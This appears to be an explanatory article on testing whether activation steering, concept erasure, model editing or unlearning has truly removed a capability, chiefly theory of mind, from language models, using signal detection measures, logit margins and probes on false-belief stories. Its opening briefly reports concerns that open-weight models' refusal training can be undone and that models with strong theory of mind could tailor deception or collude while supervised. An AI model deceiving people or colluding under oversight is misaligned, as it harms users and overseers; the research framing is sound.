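# Testing whether steering, erasure or editing has removed a capability from a language model

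## What does it mean to remove a capability from a language model?

Capability removal is the attempt to make a trained language model unable to do something it could do before, such as recalling a body of facts, writing programs in a certain language or working out what another person believes. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To remove a capability, researchers alter either the numbers the network computes as it runs or the numbers it learned in training, rather than filtering what goes into or comes out of the model. They then test the model, usually on a set of questions, and treat a drop in correct answers as evidence that the ability is gone.

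One reason to remove a capability is to prevent misuse. Anyone who can download a model can easily undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, because that training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Proud and Fram (2026) start from this problem in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. Their premise is that if developers could delete the knowledge itself, an attacker who removed the refusals would have little to recover.

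Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to others, is a less obvious target, since much of what makes an assistant useful seems to depend on it. Nguyen (2025) argues in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* that a model good at working out what people believe could draw private information out of harmless-looking conversations, or tailor a deception to its target. Several such models could exploit one another, or collude while people supervise them. Much of this is extrapolation. For example, Nguyen cites experiments in which models guessed the age, gender and education of a text's author, and reasons that a better theory of mind might extend such guesses to beliefs and preferences. Nguyen lists unlearning and activation engineering, both described below, among the ways to reduce the risks while keeping what is useful, and does not propose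 removing the ability entirely.

### Activations, layers and logits

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes each set of activations from the previous one. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt.

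Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so every token position has a running total, called the residual stream, that builds up from the first layer to the last. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel, because a late layer can use what a much earlier one added, and this makes it a natural place to intervene. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

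After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token. If a question allows two answers, the one with the higher logit is more likely, so raising the lower logit or reducing the higher one can flip the answer.

### Ways of changing a model

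Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. The usual recipe for the vector is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, A and B, which differ in the property of interest, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activation on B) − (average activation on A)

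On a new prompt, they then replace the activation h at that layer:

h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. According to *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), researchers typically choose the layer by testing the intervention on a separate set of validation prompts. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes steering as reversible because it doesn't change the weights, so removing the vector restores the original model. Steering alone therefore cannot destroy anything the weights store. At most, it makes the model fail at the task while the vector is being added.

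Directional deletion takes a direction out of the activations altogether. For a vector v of length one,

h becomes h − v(v·h)

The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v. Subtracting that much of v removes h's component along v and leaves the rest of h unchanged. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the formula at every layer and every token position so that the direction does not reappear in later layers.

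Steering and deletion look similar but have different effects. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, v is (1, 0), and two prompts give the activations (3, 4) and (−1, 4). Steering with α = −2 changes these to (1, 4) and (−3, 4), which are as far apart as before, so later layers can in principle still tell them apart. Deletion changes both to (0, 4), removing whatever distinguished the two prompts along v at that point in the network.

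Either operation also disturbs the model simply by changing its activations, so a careful experimenter repeats it with a random vector of equal length. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), deleting a direction associated with positive and negative feeling made three language models worse at judging whether a text was positive or negative, while deleting random directions did not. The paper draws a conclusion only about the direction's role while the model runs, not about the circuit that does the judging.

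Concept erasure starts from a property rather than a direction, and transforms activations so that a given class of classifier can no longer predict the property from them. These classifiers are usually linear probes, which compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Deleting a direction can also erase a property. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) credits Belrose and colleagues with the result that deleting the difference-of-means direction is enough to stop every linear probe from predicting the property.

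Model editing changes the weights to alter a chosen fact or behaviour. An edited model needs no extra step when it runs, and the change stays until someone trains or edits the model again. In practice, editing overlaps with steering, because the same steering vector can be applied temporarily or turned into a lasting edit. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector into small weight changes in the individual components whose outputs align with it or against it.

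Unlearning has a stricter meaning than its everyday use suggests. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define it as successful if the changed model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) express the same idea as minimising the distance between the changed model's output distribution and that of the retrained model.

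This definition fits a request to delete one person's records better than it fits removing a capability, because nobody can list the training documents that taught a model to, for example, track other people's beliefs. Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers also apply the word to training a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling activations and overwriting facts, none of which is guaranteed to produce a model that matches a retrained one. In their example, a model has learned from mathematical solutions its developer had no right to use. The developer could make it fail on exactly those problems and report success, while the model still used the skill it learned from them to solve other hard problems. Whether it should keep that skill depends on whether a model that never saw the solutions would also have it.

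### The false-belief story

A standard test of theory of mind uses a false-belief story, in which a character misses a change and so holds an outdated belief. Psychologists devised the test for children in the 1980s, and researchers now use it on language models. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) gives an example in which a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk without Noor seeing. The correct answer to what Noor believes is in the pitcher is oat milk, although the pitcher now holds almond milk.

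The matching true-belief story is the same except that Noor sees the swap, so the right answer is almond milk. Both stories are necessary because a model that always named what was really in the pitcher would get every true-belief story right and every false-belief story wrong, and a model that always named the original milk would do the reverse. To get both right, a model must take account of what Noor saw or use some shortcut that happens to track it.

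Zhu and colleagues therefore reported the true-belief and false-belief scores separately, along with the share of scenarios in which a model got both right. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 95% of true-belief questions correctly but only 33% of false-belief questions, and got both right in 31% of scenarios. They then trained linear probes to read from the model's activations what the character believed and what was true, and steered the model along a direction that separated the two. The false-belief score doubled to 66%, but the true-belief score fell to 85%, a loss that testing only false-belief questions would have missed. Steering along random directions had almost no effect.

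Those figures are out of date, because current models solve the classic theory-of-mind stories (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*). How they solve them affects what there is to remove.

### Capability and performance

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, while performance is what it does on one test. A model can fail a test despite having the capability, and it can also pass without having it.

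A model can fail at something it is able to do. A wrong answer may come from an ambiguous question, random variation in the generated text, or an error in how the grading script parses the reply. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. A model can also omit a whole category of output that it is able to produce. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined 300 ordinary responses from three models and found no instance of a particular kind of solution, although the models could reconstruct it when given a prompt designed to elicit it.

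A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child that sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead gets credit for recognising itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot would pass without recognising anything. Hu and colleagues conclude that "having" theory of mind can mean giving the same answers as people or arriving at them by the same computation, and that much of the disagreement about language models comes from confusing the two.

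*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory-of-mind test in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate" and a character who cannot see inside forms a false belief about its contents. Ullman changed the story by making the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original version but often failed to account for the difference in altered stories of this kind. If a model passes such a test by a shortcut, an intervention that breaks the shortcut will lower the score without removing theory of mind, because the score never depended on it.

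*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present if a model's average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through training. The definition can miss a latent capability, because the model may score below the baseline on every prompt in the chosen range. A low average, even over many questions, therefore does not show that a capability is absent unless the range includes the conditions most likely to bring it out.

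### Three claims and one inference

After an intervention, a researcher might claim that the model scores lower on tests of a capability, that it no longer uses the capability in the tested setting, or that it no longer has the capability at all. Published papers often switch between these claims, even though each needs different evidence.

A lower score is a fact about how the model performs on a test. For example, the model might have said before the intervention that Noor believed the pitcher held oat milk, and now say almond milk. Comparing the model's scores before and after the intervention on enough stories like this one shows whether it scores lower.

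The claim that the model no longer uses the ability here is an explanation of its new answers. It means that, on these stories and with this intervention in place, whatever used to take account of what Noor saw no longer affects the reply. Supporting this claim requires some knowledge of how the model reached its answers before the intervention. The score is a poor guide either way, because a model might stop using an ability and still answer correctly by another method.

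Claiming that a model no longer has an ability means claiming that the ability is absent under every suitable condition, including different question formats, different prompts and further training. Proud and Fram found that models that would not answer direct questions about certain facts could still pick the true answers from a set of candidates. The amount of further training needs a limit because, as Proud and Fram point out, an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make recovery impossible. An ability is gone if restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. By that measure, removal can partly succeed. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, report a method that slowed the return of the targeted capabilities under several kinds of attack, although sufficiently strong retraining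 brought them partly back.

Most of the trouble comes from jumping from the lowest of these claims, that the score fell, to the highest, that the capability is gone. *SCALPEL* (2026), for example, applied small weight edits to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each targeting a different language task, and presented the resulting drops in accuracy as selective capability removal. The translation edit lowered translation accuracy from 82.5% to 57.5%, while a combined measure of the model's other abilities rose slightly. This is good evidence that the edit harmed translation more than the other abilities. But the edited model still got more than half of the translation items right, and the figures don't show why it missed the others.

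A lower score shows that the intervention removed the capability only if nothing else could have lowered the score, and at least four other things can. The intervention may have created or strengthened a response bias, a tendency to favour one kind of answer regardless of the question's content. The direction it changed may encode something other than the capability, which is plausible because Sahin and colleagues shifted a model's answers about beliefs using vectors built from stories about outdated photographs. It may have damaged the model generally, so that the model does worse on many other tasks too. Or it may have suppressed the capability, so that the output no longer shows it even though the model still has everything the capability requires.

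## Why does a fall in accuracy not show that a capability is gone?

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It depends both on how well the model distinguishes between kinds of case and on which answer it favours, so a change in either can lower it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that tests whether models call a software tool only when they should. Two open models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 65% and 64%, averaged over the cases where a call was right and the cases where it was wrong. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often when it should not have. The two models distinguished between the cases about equally well but needed opposite corrections.

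Signal detection theory, from the study of human perception, measures sensitivity and response bias separately. It assumes that each question gives the observer some evidence, and that the observer gives one answer if the evidence is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence when one answer is correct and the average when the other is correct, in units of the evidence's spread. Response bias is the position of the threshold.

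### Sensitivity and bias on belief stories

In a false-belief test the two kinds of case are true-belief and false-belief stories. The two possible answers are how things really are (almond milk, in the story about Noor) and how they were before (oat milk). Let TB and FB be the accuracies on the two kinds of story, and let z be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

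d′ = z(TB) + z(FB)

b = ½[z(TB) − z(FB)]

Here d′ is the sensitivity and b is the bias toward reality, which is positive when the model leans towards naming how things really are. Dong and colleagues use an equivalent formula for sensitivity, z(H) − z(FA), where H is the hit rate and FA is the false alarm rate. If "almond milk" is the response of interest, a hit is giving that response when Noor saw the swap, so H is TB. A false alarm is giving it when she didn't see the swap, so FA is 1 − FB, and z(1 − FB) equals −z(FB).

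Mistral-7B scored 95% on true-belief stories and 33% on false-belief stories, which gives a d′ of 1.2 and a b of 1.0. Its answers therefore depended more on what the character saw than the 33% suggests. Zhu and colleagues list scores for GPT-3.5 of 97% on true-belief stories and 19% on false-belief stories when the question was what the character would do next. Even those scores give a d′ of 1.0, with a b of 1.4.

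False-belief accuracy can fall sharply without any change in d′. In an invented example, a model gets 93.3% of both true-belief and false-belief stories right, so each z is 1.5, d′ is 3 and b is 0. An intervention then pushes every answer towards reality, raising b to 3 and changing nothing else. Solving the two formulas gives z(TB) = d′/2 + b = 4.5 and z(FB) = d′/2 − b = −1.5. True-belief accuracy rises to almost 100% and false-belief accuracy falls to 6.7%.

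| Invented model | d′ | b | True-belief accuracy | False-belief accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 3 | 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Bias added, nothing lost | 3 | 3 | almost 100% | 6.7% |
| Sensitivity lost, no bias | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity lost, total bias | 0 | very large | 100% | 0% |

The model still separates the two kinds of story exactly as well as before, but a researcher who tested only false-belief stories would see accuracy fall from 93% to 7%. Averaging over both kinds would not help much, because the average falls to 53%, close to chance. A model that had lost the distinction entirely and always named the real contents would score 100% on the other stories and 0% on the false-belief stories, which is hard to tell from this model's almost 100% and 6.7%. In a test with 20 false-belief stories, the difference would be one or two correct answers.

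### Where d′ breaks down

Both formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution in each kind of story and that the two distributions have equal variance. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the equal-variance assumption on three small language models answering factual questions, using the probability a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. The evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones, in some conditions nearly twice as much.

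Unequal spread in the evidence may be less of a problem for belief stories than for factual questions, but where it occurs, d′ can fall even though no sensitivity has been lost. Suppose the evidence has a standard deviation of 2 on true-belief stories and 1 on false-belief stories, and the averages lie 1.5 above and 1.5 below the threshold. Then TB accuracy is 77.3%, FB accuracy is 93.3% and d′ is 2.25. The same push towards reality as before changes the accuracies to 98.8% and 6.7%, and d′ falls by two-thirds, to 0.75, although only the bias has changed. Cacioli uses a measure that allows for unequal spread, but estimating the spread takes more than one pair of accuracies.

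Scores near 100% cause a separate problem, because the estimate of d′ then depends heavily on how many stories the researcher used. The function z becomes very steep there, with z(99%) at 2.3, z(99.9%) at 3.1 and z(100%) infinite. After the push towards reality, the invented model with a d′ of 3 would miss about three true-belief stories in a million, so a test with 200 of them would almost certainly show a perfect score. Researchers usually replace a perfect score on n trials with (n − 0.5)/n, as *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) does for people sorting images into hazardous and safe. With 200 stories the replacement score is 99.75%, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 instead of 3. With 1,000 stories, d′ is about 1.8.

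### Ranking stories by the logit margin

The way round both problems is to look at how strongly the model prefers an answer instead of only which one it prefers. For each story, the logit margin is

m = (logit of the real state) − (logit of the earlier state)

The model gives the real state as its answer when the margin m is above zero. A pure bias adds the same amount to every margin, which can change many answers but doesn't change how the stories rank by margin. If what the character saw still affects the model's output, true-belief stories will tend to have larger margins than false-belief stories, even when every margin is above zero and every answer is the same.

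The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures this. The ROC curve plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true-belief story has a larger margin than a randomly chosen false-belief story. An AUC of 50% means that the margins are no better than chance at telling the two kinds of story apart, and 100% means that they separate them perfectly. When the equal-variance assumption holds, AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the first invented model, AUC is 98.3% both before and after the push towards reality. For the model with unequal spread, it is 91% both times, although d′ fell by two-thirds.

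Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, on decisions about when to act. They steered four models towards acting, then trained each to imitate its own steered copy, which stored the shift in the weights. For one of them, Mistral-Small-24B, accuracy fell by about ten points on a test of whether a question needs a tool. The model already answered yes to almost every question that needed one, so a stronger tendency to answer yes could add little except false alarms. But AUC stayed within two percentage points of its old value on that test, as it did for all four models on all five benchmarks where the researchers could compute it. Accuracy alone would have suggested that training had damaged the model's ability to tell which questions need a tool.

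Their main test set also contains pairs that work like a true-belief and a false-belief story, in which the same tool appears in one situation that it helps and another that it makes worse. A model that ignores the situation gives both questions about the same margin, while a model that is merely too willing to say yes may do so for both but still gives a larger margin when the tool helps. A researcher can check for bias more directly by adding a constant to the logit of one answer. Subtracting 3 from every margin of the biased model in the invented example restores 93.3% accuracy on both kinds of story, but no constant can do that for a model with a d′ of 0. Dong and colleagues used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose such a constant, and it did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

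Ranking has weaknesses too. If the options are labeled a and b in random order, a preference for one letter raises some margins and lowers others, which blurs the ranking unless the researcher presents each story in both orders and averages the two. An AUC above 50% also doesn't show that the model is responding to anything about belief, since it might be responding to the word "not" in "does not see". AUC can also rise while a model gets worse. Cacioli found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased AUC and lowered accuracy in every model tested. Different temperatures produced different answers, so the AUC scores came from ranking different things. A test with two fixed options avoids this problem.

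### Chance level, pairs and unreadable answers

With two options, a model whose answers are unrelated to the question will score 50% on average, provided the correct option is equally often first and second. A model that guesses at random will usually score between 43% and 57% on 200 independent stories, and between 47% and 53% on 1,000.

Destroying a distinction without adding a bias moves accuracy towards 50%, so a fall from 93% to 7% means that the model is systematically choosing the wrong answer. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced BigToM, the collection of belief stories that includes Noor's, in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. They found that most of their models scored far below chance when inferring a character's belief from the character's actions, and concluded that these models reliably attributed the wrong belief. On false-belief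 stories, a bias towards the answer that matches reality is enough to produce such a score.

A d′ below zero or an AUC below 50% means that the model's evidence itself points the wrong way. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI, but the models' confidence ratings differed. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked the messages in the right direction, with an AUC between 69% and 90% depending on the prompt, whereas GPT-5.4-mini's ranked them in the wrong direction, at 20% to 34%. Laubrock argues that a general reluctance to answer "AI" cannot explain GPT-5.4-mini's result, because it shifts the threshold equally for all messages and cannot make human messages look more artificial than AI messages.

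BigToM has 200 story templates, with 25 versions of each. Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also gets the matching true-belief story right. A model that answers "oat milk" only because it failed to track that the oat milk was swapped out therefore gets no credit. A model that guesses independently on each story gets both stories in a pair right 25% of the time.

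Paired scoring guards well against that shortcut, but it cannot distinguish bias from lost sensitivity. In the invented example, the biased model's paired score falls from at least about 87% to below 7%. A model that had lost the distinction and guessed would score 25%, so the biased model looks more damaged even though it kept all its sensitivity.

Many tests also mark a reply wrong if the grading script cannot parse it. Zhu and colleagues asked for answers in a fixed format and marked anything else, such as an expression of uncertainty, as invalid. They attribute part of the fall in true-belief accuracy after steering to such replies. Computing d′ does not correct for them. If a model that gets 93.3% of both kinds of story right starts giving unparseable replies to one story in five, both accuracies fall to about 75% and d′ falls from 3 to 1.3. Leaving those replies out of the calculation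 helps only if the model gives them equally often on easy and hard stories, so a careful report also states how many there were. Scoring by logits always yields a choice, but that choice means little if the model gives nearly all its probability to a token that is neither answer.

### A steering result below chance

The same checks apply when accuracy rises. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, with a vector built from correct and incorrect answers to BigToM stories. Steering raised accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. They also trained linear probes to detect 45 kinds of mental activity in the model's activations. Steering raised the probes' readings for emotional activities and lowered those for analytical ones. Chulo and Joshi concluded that successful theory of mind in language models depends on emotional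 understanding.

Each question offered two answers, labelled a and b in random order, and the answer whose letter had the higher probability counted as the model's choice. Chance accuracy is therefore 50%. The model wrongly chose the answer describing the real state of things in about two-thirds of the stories before steering and slightly more than half afterwards, so its accuracy was below chance both times.

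Whether anything improved depends on the model's accuracy on the true-belief stories, which Chulo and Joshi don't report. If the unsteered model got 95% of them right, as Mistral-7B did, its d′ would be about 1.2, and the rise from 32.5% to 46.7% could mean any of the following.

| Assumed true-belief accuracy after steering | d′ after steering | What steering did |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6 | Raised sensitivity |
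| 90% | 1.2 | Reduced the bias toward reality only |
| 53.3% | 0 | Destroyed sensitivity |

Steering turned 217 wrong answers into right ones, but the number of right answers grew by only 142, so 75 right answers must have become wrong. If steering had only pushed the model uniformly away from reality, it would have corrected some false-belief answers and spoiled none. It therefore also had some less consistent effect, unless the researchers reshuffled the options between the two runs and the model preferred one letter.

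The baseline accuracy was so low that almost any disturbance that made the answers more random would have raised it. A matched random control is therefore especially important, but the paper does not report one. It also doesn't explain how a benchmark with 200 templates supplied 1,000 false-belief questions, or whether the test excluded the stories used to build the vector. Like the accuracy figures, the conclusion about emotion rests on comparing two runs that both did worse than guessing, which is poor evidence of what successful perspective-taking requires.

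### When a probe finds the right belief and the answer is wrong

Accuracy, d′ and AUC are all calculated from a model's answers, so they can miss information that the model holds but that doesn't affect those answers. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, looked for such information in 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They gave each model a BigToM story followed by a statement such as "the pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the character believed it.

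A probe could read the truth accurately from every model, reaching 95% even for the smallest, which had 70 million parameters. The character's belief was harder to read and became readable only in the middle layers, with an accuracy of about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. Yet when that model had to choose between two answers, it got only 52% of true-belief stories and 44% of false-belief stories right. This gives a d′ of about zero, so its answers alone showed no ability to track beliefs.

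A probe with thousands of adjustable weights might succeed by memorising quirks of its training data. To check for this, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these did no better than chance. They also compressed the activations to between 2 and 1,000 dimensions before training, and generally kept most of the accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the model uses. These controls make memorisation unlikely for the Llama models, but accuracy on the Pythia models was too low to support the same conclusion. However, adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered the probes' accuracy on the character's belief, while their accuracy on the truth stayed high.

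The controls don't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers train a probe on the correct labels, and it will use any pattern in the activations that helps predict them, even one that has no effect on the output. Some of these patterns may be little more than a copy of the input. In Laubrock's experiments, simple classifiers using only short sequences of words could distinguish human from AI texts well, so a probe's success on activations is weak evidence of what the model has worked out. The character's belief is a better case, because neither what the character saw nor what the statement claims is enough on its own to determine it. If a linear probe can detect the combination, the model has probably done some of the combining, but it may still produce its answer in another way.

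Laubrock shows this with simple true and false statements, some of them negated. In every model, probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered poorly, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant later repaired their answers. On the authorship task, the same training lowered the sensitivity (d′) of the answers by 0.34 on average, while probes still separated the two kinds of text well. Even a real loss of sensitivity in the answers can therefore leave the information in the model.

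A model can score far above chance on pairs of stories without reading them, as two models in Bortoletto and colleagues' study may have done. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 got 44% of true-belief stories right, 44% of false-belief stories and 44% of pairs, and had the same three scores on two other tasks. Its chat version scored 56%, 56% and 55% on the main task. Guessing would be expected to get 25% of pairs right. Since 44 and 56 add up to 100, most likely one model nearly always chose the first option and the other nearly always chose the second, with the correct answer in the same position in both stories of a pair. Testing each story with the options in both orders would show whether this happened.

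To find out whether a representation affects the answer, researchers have to change it. Bortoletto and colleagues steered the models with vectors built from right and wrong answers. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, true-belief accuracy rose from 84% to 97% and false-belief accuracy from 56% to 94%. This raises d′ from 1.1 to 3.4, and a shift in bias cannot raise both accuracies. For most of the other models, the published true-belief and false-belief scores come from different layers or steering strengths, so a d′ computed from them would not describe any setup that was tested. The result for the 13-billion-parameter model still does not show that the model normally uses the direction the probe reads, because the steering vector came from a different calculation. Showing that would require altering the probe's own direction, altering a random one by the same amount, and comparing how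 the answers change.

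## How can a bias toward reality look like the loss of theory of mind?

A model that cannot track beliefs gets the standard true-belief stories right and the standard false-belief stories wrong. A model that tracks beliefs but has a strong bias toward reality does the same. If an intervention produces this pattern, the answers alone don't show whether it destroyed the ability to track beliefs or only added a bias.

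Ranking the stories by logit margin can expose a bias, but it doesn't show that the model responds to anything about belief. A more direct approach is to add stories on which the two models would behave differently.

| Story | Model that cannot track beliefs | Model that tracks beliefs but favours reality |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Right | Right |
| False belief | Wrong, names the real state | Wrong, names the real state |
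| Outdated photograph | Right, if the loss is specific to beliefs | Wrong, if the bias extends to records |
| Three locations | Names the real location, and its second choice ignores what the character saw | Names the real location, and its second choice is the believed one |
| Real location unknown | Guesses or copies | Right |

### Photographs, unknown locations and third locations

In a photograph story, a photographer takes a picture of a food truck on Elm Avenue, the owner then drives the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where the truck is in the photograph. As in a false-belief story, the right answer is the truck's old location, but nobody's beliefs are involved. Zaitchik (1990), in *When representations conflict with reality*, found that preschool children have at least as much trouble with this kind of problem as with a false-belief story, which suggests that their difficulty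 is not specific to reasoning about minds. However, Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies of adults in which one region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs.

A model that answers questions about outdated photographs correctly but gets false beliefs wrong has a problem with beliefs in particular. Failure on both is harder to interpret because it could come from a bias toward reality or from the loss of a more general ability to distinguish an old record from the present situation.

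Stories that don't reveal an object's real location come from research on brain damage. In *Seeing it my way*, Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2005) tested WBA, a man whose stroke had damaged the right prefrontal and temporal parts of his brain. He did badly on a task where he had to infer a character's false belief about an object's location while knowing where the object really was. He did well on a second task that required the same kind of inference but didn't reveal the object's new location. WBA could therefore work out what someone else believed, but had trouble setting aside what he knew himself. The first task alone would have suggested that he could not reason about beliefs.

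A written version needs care, because removing the real state from the story can leave only one answer to copy. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thought another believed about an object's colour. The model scored 28% when the story named both the believed and the real colour, but 94% when the story named only one. It could repeat the only colour available, so the higher score did not mean it had become better at tracking beliefs.

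A test can avoid this problem by naming two earlier states and leaving the current one unknown. Suppose Noor fills the pitcher with oat milk, a coworker replaces it with soy milk, and later, while Noor is out, the coworker refills it from an unlabelled carton. Noor believes the pitcher holds soy milk if she saw the first swap and oat milk if she missed it. The model has no known real state to default to, and it cannot get both versions right by copying the same milk from the story each time.

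Labelling the last carton "almond milk" gives the story three states. A model with a strong bias will now answer "almond milk" in both versions. But the bias raises only the logit for almond milk, so the researcher can ignore that answer and compare the logits for oat and soy. If the difference between them depends on what Noor saw, the model is still tracking something about her belief. None of the experiments below includes this comparison, which limits what they can show.

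### Steering away from reality

The results of Zhu and colleagues' 2024 experiment show how a change of bias can look like a gain in theory of mind. Steering doubled Mistral-7B's false-belief accuracy to 66%, but d′ rose only from 1.20 to 1.45, while the bias toward reality, b, fell from 1.04 to 0.31. With 100 stories of each kind, the rise in d′ has a standard error of about 0.22, so it could easily be due to chance. The fall in b is more than six times its standard error. If steering had changed only the bias, false-belief accuracy would still have reached 61%.

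The results from different steering directions support the same conclusion. Steering towards a probe's direction for "true according to the character" had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 96% on true-belief stories and 30% on false-belief stories. Steering away from "true in fact" lowered true-belief accuracy to 84% and raised false-belief accuracy to 49%, which halved b and slightly lowered d′. The most effective direction came from a probe for false statements that the character believes, so steering along it also pushes the model away from reality.

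Zhu and colleagues also list each story on which Mistral's answer changed from wrong to right or the reverse. Steering corrected 33 false-belief answers. In 13 of these, the unsteered model had already stated the right belief but given the wrong option's letter. In one story, for example, a fox steals the eggs from Carlos's nest without him seeing. The unsteered model chose the letter for "the fox has stolen the eggs" and then wrote that Carlos believes the nest contains eggs. In three more stories, the model chose the wrong letter but wrote that the character was unaware of the change or did not know the true situation. So in about half of the corrected stories, the model had already accounted for what the character missed, and steering mainly changed which letter it gave.

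Grading also affected the true-belief score. Ten true-belief answers were graded right without steering and wrong with it, but three of those gave the right letter in a form that the grading script did not accept. Counting these three as right would raise the steered d′ to about 1.6. Counting the 13 misplaced letters as right would raise the unsteered d′ to at least 1.5. The apparent gain in sensitivity therefore depends heavily on how the researcher grades replies that don't fit the format. Several of the true-belief answers that were really wrong named the earlier state and added a remark such as "initially" or "at the time of pouring", as if the question were about that earlier time.

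The problem is clearer in DeepSeek-7B, the other model. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of scenarios in which it got both stories right rose only from 37% to 38%. By subtraction, the share in which it got only the false-belief story right rose from about 10% to 36%.

| Share of scenarios | Both right | Only true-belief right | Only false-belief right | Neither right |
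|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 31% | 64% | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 58% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 37% | 36% | 10% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 38% | 25% | 36% | 1% |

Leaving invalid replies aside, a model that gets only the true-belief story right has named the real state both times, and one that gets only the false-belief story right has named the earlier state both times. Steering made DeepSeek name the earlier state both times in far more scenarios, but barely changed the share of scenarios in which it got both stories right. d′ still rises from 0.5 to 1.0, because fewer scenarios had two wrong answers.

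Steering seems to have changed two of DeepSeek's preferences at once, one between the real and the earlier state and one between the option letters. It changed 59 of the model's scores. Thirty-two false-belief answers became right and 16 true-belief answers became wrong, as a push away from reality would produce. The other 11 changed in the opposite direction, and in all of them the model moved from option b to option a. It made that same move in at least 50 of the 59 cases.

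Mistral's result is more favourable, since the share of scenarios it fully solved nearly doubled. But removing a bias can cause such an increase by itself if the model already had larger margins on true-belief than on false-belief stories. On a harder task, where the model had to infer a character's belief from their actions, true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, false-belief accuracy rose from 22% to 44%, and d′ fell from 0.6 to 0.1. Invalid replies may account for some of the fall in d′, but a researcher who reported only the false-belief scores would have called this result an improvement too.

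### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that separate a false belief from a true one, then tested whether those parts have anything to do with beliefs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each. An attention head is a unit that gathers information from earlier tokens independently of the other heads in its layer. To measure a head's contribution, they used a method called patching. They recorded the head's output at the last token of one prompt, substituted it at the last token of another, and measured how much the difference between the two answers' logits changed.

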